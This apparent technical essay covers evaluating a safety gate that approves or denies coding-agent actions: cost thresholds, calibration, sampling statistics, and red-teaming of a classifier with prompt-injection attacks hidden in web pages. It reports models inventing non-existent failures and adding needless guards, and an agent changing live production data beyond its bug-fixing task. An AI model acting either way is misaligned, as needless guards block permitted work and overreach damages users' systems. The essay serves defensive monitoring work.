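Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of wrongly approving it and C the cost of wrongly denying it. Assume that right decisions cost nothing. Approving the action then costs pH on average, and denying it costs (1 − p)C. Denying is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

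p > C/(C + H).

Suppose a wrong denial wastes $5 of somebody's time and a wrong approval would destroy data worth $10,000. The gate should then deny an action if its chance of doing harm is above 5/10,005, or about one in 2,000 (0.05%). If the server keeps backups, so that the same mistake costs only $50 to repair, the threshold rises to 5/55, or about 9%. The backups let the operator accept about 180 times as high a chance of harm per action, and few improvements to the gate itself could do as much.

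An operator can use these thresholds to change how they act on the gate's existing verdicts. In the earlier 1-in-1,000 example, Anthropic's fast filter flags about 8,100 actions that the second stage then approves, and about one in 780 of those (0.13%) is dangerous. That is above the first threshold and far below the second. If a mistake on any of these actions would cost $10,000, denying them all would waste about $40,000 of people's time and prevent about $100,000 of damage. If a mistake would cost $50, the operator should let them run.

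A gate can also ask the user. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold for asking instead of acting. Asking takes the user's time whether or not the action is harmful, so it is better than acting when the probability of a mistake exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of the mistake. If a question costs $1 and the user always answers correctly, the gate should ask about the $50 actions once the risk passes 2%, and deny them without asking only above 80%. But if users catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's hired testers did, asking is never the cheapest option for either kind of action, because whenever asking costs less than approving, denying costs even less.

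Describing the costs in the gate's instructions doesn't always work. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake cost four times as much as a question, its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%. The share reached 79% when the model also reasoned step by step. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) estimated probabilities from repeated model outputs and applied the cost rule to them, which led to lower-cost decisions than asking the model what to do. This took eleven outputs per decision instead of one, and for reasoning models, stating the costs in the prompt closed much of the gap. Derner also warns that a small number of outputs gives coarse probabilities. Ten yes-or-no outputs can produce only multiples of 10%, which is too coarse for a threshold of 0.05%.

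### Does a score of 10% mean 10%?

The rule works only if the gate's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the actions scored 10% turn out to be harmful. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant error in the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount. If a gate underestimates every risk by one percentage point, a 9% threshold is effectively 10%, which hardly matters. But a 0.05% threshold is effectively 1.05%, so the gate approves actions up to 20 times riskier than intended.

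Raw scores from models are often further off than that. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured ten existing models that screen text for harmful content and found that their scores differed from the observed frequencies by 9.5 to 26 percentage points on average. An operator who needs a low threshold should therefore group actions with similar scores and use the harm rate observed in each group.

Adjusting the gate is difficult because the recorded outcomes come from actions the gate selected. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if the selection depends only on the score and chance. Calibration generally fails if whoever selects also uses other information about the outcome.

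They found a large failure of this kind in Microsoft's advertising system, where a model scores how relevant each ad is to a search. Its scores were off by less than two percentage points on average when the model produced them. After later filters removed some ads, the scores of the remaining ads were off by about eight points, although nobody had changed the model. Refitting the scores to those remaining ads cut the error at that stage by 60% in one region and 71% in another.

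If a gate decides on the score alone, 5% of the approved actions scored at 5% should do harm, and the operator can check this directly. If users also refuse some of those actions, for example because they know the database is live, the ones that run will be safer than their scores suggest. Denied actions have no outcome to judge, unlike the ads that nobody saw at Microsoft, whose relevance people could still rate. To check scores above the threshold, the operator has to replay denied actions or release some at random, and weight the released ones to account for their chance of selection.

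In an example with 1,000 denials scored about 10%, half are local and half affect a shared server. The gate releases one in five of the local denials and one in 25 of those affecting the server.

| | Local | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Denied by the threshold | 500 | 500 |
| Released | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful among the released | 4 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful in total | 20 | 75 |

The weighted estimate is 95 in 1,000, or 9.5%, so the scores look well calibrated, though the estimate is rough because it rests on only seven harmful releases. Dividing 7 by 120 would give 5.8%, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the gate's scores are too high. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tested this kind of weighting in a simulation where the predicted risks were known to be right. The average prediction was 41.3%, and the weighted outcomes gave 41.8%.

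### What a few cases can show

To calculate a 95% interval for a share p̂ of n cases, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval for small samples:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives the range of 9% to 30% mentioned earlier for the roughly nine misses in Anthropic's 52 real cases. The textbook method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails when a test finds no errors, because its interval then has zero width, which implies that the gate is certain to be perfect.

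A run of harmless approvals doesn't show that the harm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent approvals is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the 0.05% threshold, an operator needs about 6,000 approvals with no harm, or about 9,500 with one harmful approval. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same calculation for safety tests. The largest test set it reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a harm rate of one in 1,000.

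Repeating a test scenario provides less evidence than testing a new one. In August, Anthropic published an outside evaluation of auto mode in which none of 720 attacks hidden in web pages and other material succeeded. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the gate responds to a scenario the same way every time, the limit is closer to 4%.

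Comparing two versions of a gate takes more cases than measuring one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends setting the number of tests beforehand, based on the error rates the tester will tolerate. The table shows how many dangerous cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the miss rate has halved, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Miss rate before and after | Dangerous cases for each version |
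|---|---|
| 17% to 8.5% | 240 |
| 12% to 6% | 360 |
| 7% to 3.5% | 640 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |

These numbers are for tests in which each version gets its own cases. Giving both versions the same cases takes far fewer, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends this design with McNemar's test, which checks whether the disagreements favour one version by more than chance. If the new version fixes half of the misses in the first row and makes no new ones, about 90 cases are enough. If it also misses 2% of the cases the old version caught, you need about 170.

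### Find, fix and retest

Apollo Research, the safety company that tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, ran a cycle of this kind with Anthropic in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds uncommitted changes. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

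On that held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set matters because a developer can make the gate catch every attack on a list without making it better at catching others. If the classifier misses twelve attacks that upload files to a particular website, a rule against that website will stop all twelve but won't stop uploads to other sites. A version can also score well by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 100 attacks, and every version has a true miss rate of 12%. If their errors are independent, the best will probably appear to miss only about 6%, but it would still miss about 12% of fresh attacks. For the same reason, a held-out set loses its value once the team starts choosing between versions by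 their scores on it.

The cycle is good evidence that the fixes worked on new attacks. But Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode's verdicts vary between identical tests, so the new version may have caught some of the earlier misses by chance. Running the old version twice would show how many. Anthropic also doesn't report how the fixes affected harmless actions in the pilot, and a gate can catch more attacks by denying more actions of every kind.

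Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists problems that a single retest won't settle. One is whether a gate should deny a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Denying early blocks harmless drafts, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

### Retraining on the gate's own approvals

Operators can also retrain a gate on its past results, but those results cover only the actions it approved. The one-parameter example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows how wrong this can make a gate. Suppose all actions are harmless, and the gate approves file edits, which make up 10% of them, and denies deletions, which make up the other 90%. If the operator could see every outcome, the best fit would be a gate that approves everything. But the gate's log contains only edits that went well, and a gate retrained on it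 will predict, as confidently as it can, that deletions are dangerous.

Retraining more times doesn't help. The paper simulates a lender that retrains 400 times, with about 100,000 applicants each time, while its decisions also change people's credit scores. Training only on accepted applicants gave a result further from the full-records solution than the paper's own method did. That method sets a lowest and a highest plausible repayment rate for each rejected applicant and trains against the worst case. To narrow the range, it assumes that similar applicants repay at similar rates. The lender can't learn how close those rates are from accepted applicants alone, so in one version of the experiment it estimates this from a few applicants accepted at random. A gate's operator would likewise need to release some actions at random, or use replays that have proved reliable.

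### Guards against failures that never happened

Models increasingly write the gate's rules. A model reads logs of failures, proposes a new check and keeps the check if the failures stop. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a model does when there is nothing to fix.

In one experiment, models received records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and labelled legal. The models could switch on several guards, including one against a "special-rule violation" that never occurred in these records. When the records had no notable pattern, the models switched on that guard in 0 of 60 runs. When some games happened to repeat a square, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that did not exist. One of the five models accounted for 11 of those 15 runs.

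The invented failures appeared only when the pattern resembled a familiar rule from other board games, nobody had stated that the list of rules was complete, and the instructions assumed that the games contained failures. Removing any one of these conditions brought the count to zero.

In a second experiment, the model could add guards over several rounds but never remove them. Even with neutral instructions and a perfect score displayed, the model had added the needless guard by the fourth round in 11 of 60 runs. Wang and colleagues then accepted a guard only if the model cited a real failure that the guard would have stopped. Under this rule, the model never added the needless guard and still added the necessary ones in every run.

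The experiment was small and used one artificial game, where the needless guard did no damage. On a real gate, a rule against a failure that never happens could still block harmless actions. The operator would see a growing number of denials and no harm, which would look like success.

Requiring a confirmed failure before adding a rule is a good default, but an operator can't wait for a real leak of the customer database before writing a rule to prevent one. A planted case that the gate wrongly approves can serve as the confirmed failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends turning each real incident into a permanent test. Experts may retire a test, but nobody may drop one just so that a new version passes. Old tests take little effort to keep, but old guards can cause wrong denials every day, so the operator should recheck the guards and remove any that stop neither a real failure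 nor a planted one.

### After one vivid incident

People also tighten rules too far after a single bad outcome. In Ontario, after a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin had a serious bleed, the odds that the doctor would prescribe it to their next patients fell by about 21%, though this estimate is imprecise and only borderline significant. When a patient not taking warfarin had a stroke, which the drug might have prevented, the doctor's prescribing did not change significantly. Operators probably also react to harm that follows an approval but overlook the harm a denial causes.

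The threshold rule can be used to check whether an incident justifies changing the gate. In the earlier example of 40 remote deletions, one more loss raised the estimated risk from 5% to 7.3%. On the server with backups, that is still below the 9% threshold, so the gate should keep approving these deletions. The incident would justify a change if it showed that the damage was worse than assumed. If restoring the work cost $500 instead of $50, the threshold would fall to 1%, and the gate should have been denying these deletions all along.

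### When the agent, the model or the policy changes

Error rates go out of date. A new version of the agent may propose more dangerous actions, or hide them in longer scripts, and then the old estimates of risk no longer apply.

Changing the model behind the gate can change the gate's threshold even if the instructions stay the same. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score the severity of problems in 2,904 recorded runs on a scale from 1 to 10. In one run, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process and changed live data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored this 2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 5 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7, so a gate that stops anything scored 6 or more would stop the agent only if it used GPT-5.5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found similar differences between models in the same family.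 GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its answers were 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%.

Changing the policy changes which decisions are right. For example, Anthropic recently changed its policy so that the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, even at the user's request. Approving an upload that the user had asked for might have been right under the old policy but would be wrong under the new one. Labels made under the old policy therefore have to be rechecked before anyone uses them to grade the new gate.

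Published comparisons also become outdated. In the evaluation with hidden attacks, 5.83% of them succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Auto-review, but Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version the week before publication.

Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox, how often the reviewer denies it, how much delay this adds and how often users override a denial. These figures are quick to collect but noisy. If the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests one month and 14 of 720 the next, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the underlying denial rate had not changed. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes a more formal alarm. It uses audited runs to set a threshold, updates a measure of drift after each step of a new run, and hands the run to a person or a safer tool if the measure crosses a limit.

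When the denial rate changes, the operator can find the cause by running both versions of the gate on stored inputs from both months. If the versions deny the same share of last month's actions, and both deny a larger share of this month's, the agent or its tasks have changed. If they differ on the same inputs, the gate caused the change. Apollo Research plans to repeat its attacks whenever a company ships a new version of a monitor or the agents become riskier.

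### A monthly routine

If an operator's gate handles 100,000 actions a month with the error rates of the 1-in-1,000 example, it denies 483 and approves 99,517. The operator sorts these decisions by what can be learned about them.

| Calls | Number | Method | Monthly sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials with only local effects | 300 | Replay | All; people label authorisation for 100 |
| Denials that affect other systems but can be undone | 120 | Random release | 20 |
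| Denials that can be neither copied nor undone | 63 | Case review | All |
| Approvals that the fast filter had flagged | 8,100 | Model grader | All; people check what it marks and 100 others |
| Other approvals | 91,400 | Human labels | 500 at random |
| Planted cases | – | Test with known answers | 240 dangerous, 240 harmless |

The split of the denials is invented, and an operator with more work on outside services could replay fewer of them. If the model grader marks 100 approvals, and two people each spend two minutes on every action in the human samples, labelling takes about 60 hours a month.

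The month then goes as follows:

1. In the first week, the operator reruns the planted cases. If the gate misses 41 of the 240 dangerous ones, the interval is 13% to 22%. The operator compares the verdicts on individual cases with last month's to look for drift.
2. In the second week, engineers replay the local denials. They also replay 50 approved actions and compare the results with what really happened, to check the sandbox.
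3. In the third week, people label the samples without seeing the gate's verdicts. Any real loss gets a full incident review, with a grade for the decision before the reviewers learn the outcome.
4. In the fourth week, the operator weights the results, calculates the intervals and decides what to change.

The 500 random approvals sampled each month become more informative as they accumulate. One month without harm shows only that the harm rate is below 0.6%. A year without harm gives 6,000 approvals, enough to put the rate below 0.05%, provided the gate and the agent have stayed much the same.

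For each decision, the operator can use a rule from *AgentAssay* (2026), which returns "pass" or "fail" only if the whole interval lies on one side of the limit, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the 120 reversible denials are deletions on the server with backups, where the threshold is 9%. After three months, the operator has released 60 and found 2 harmful. The interval runs from 1% to 11%, so the result is inconclusive and the gate stays as it is. After six months, 4 of 120 have done harm. The interval is now 1% to 8%, so the operator has good reason to start approving these deletions. The operator should fix these two dates in advance, because checking every week and stopping at the first favourable result leads to more errors than the intervals imply.

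Before the change takes effect, a colleague who had no part in it writes 170 new dangerous cases, each with a harmless twin, and runs both versions of the gate on them. If the new version approves more of the harmless deletions and catches at least as many dangerous actions of other kinds, the operator switches over. Every deletion of this kind then runs and has an outcome to check, so the operator can stop the random releases. If the harm rate for these deletions climbs above 9%, the operator can go back to denying them.
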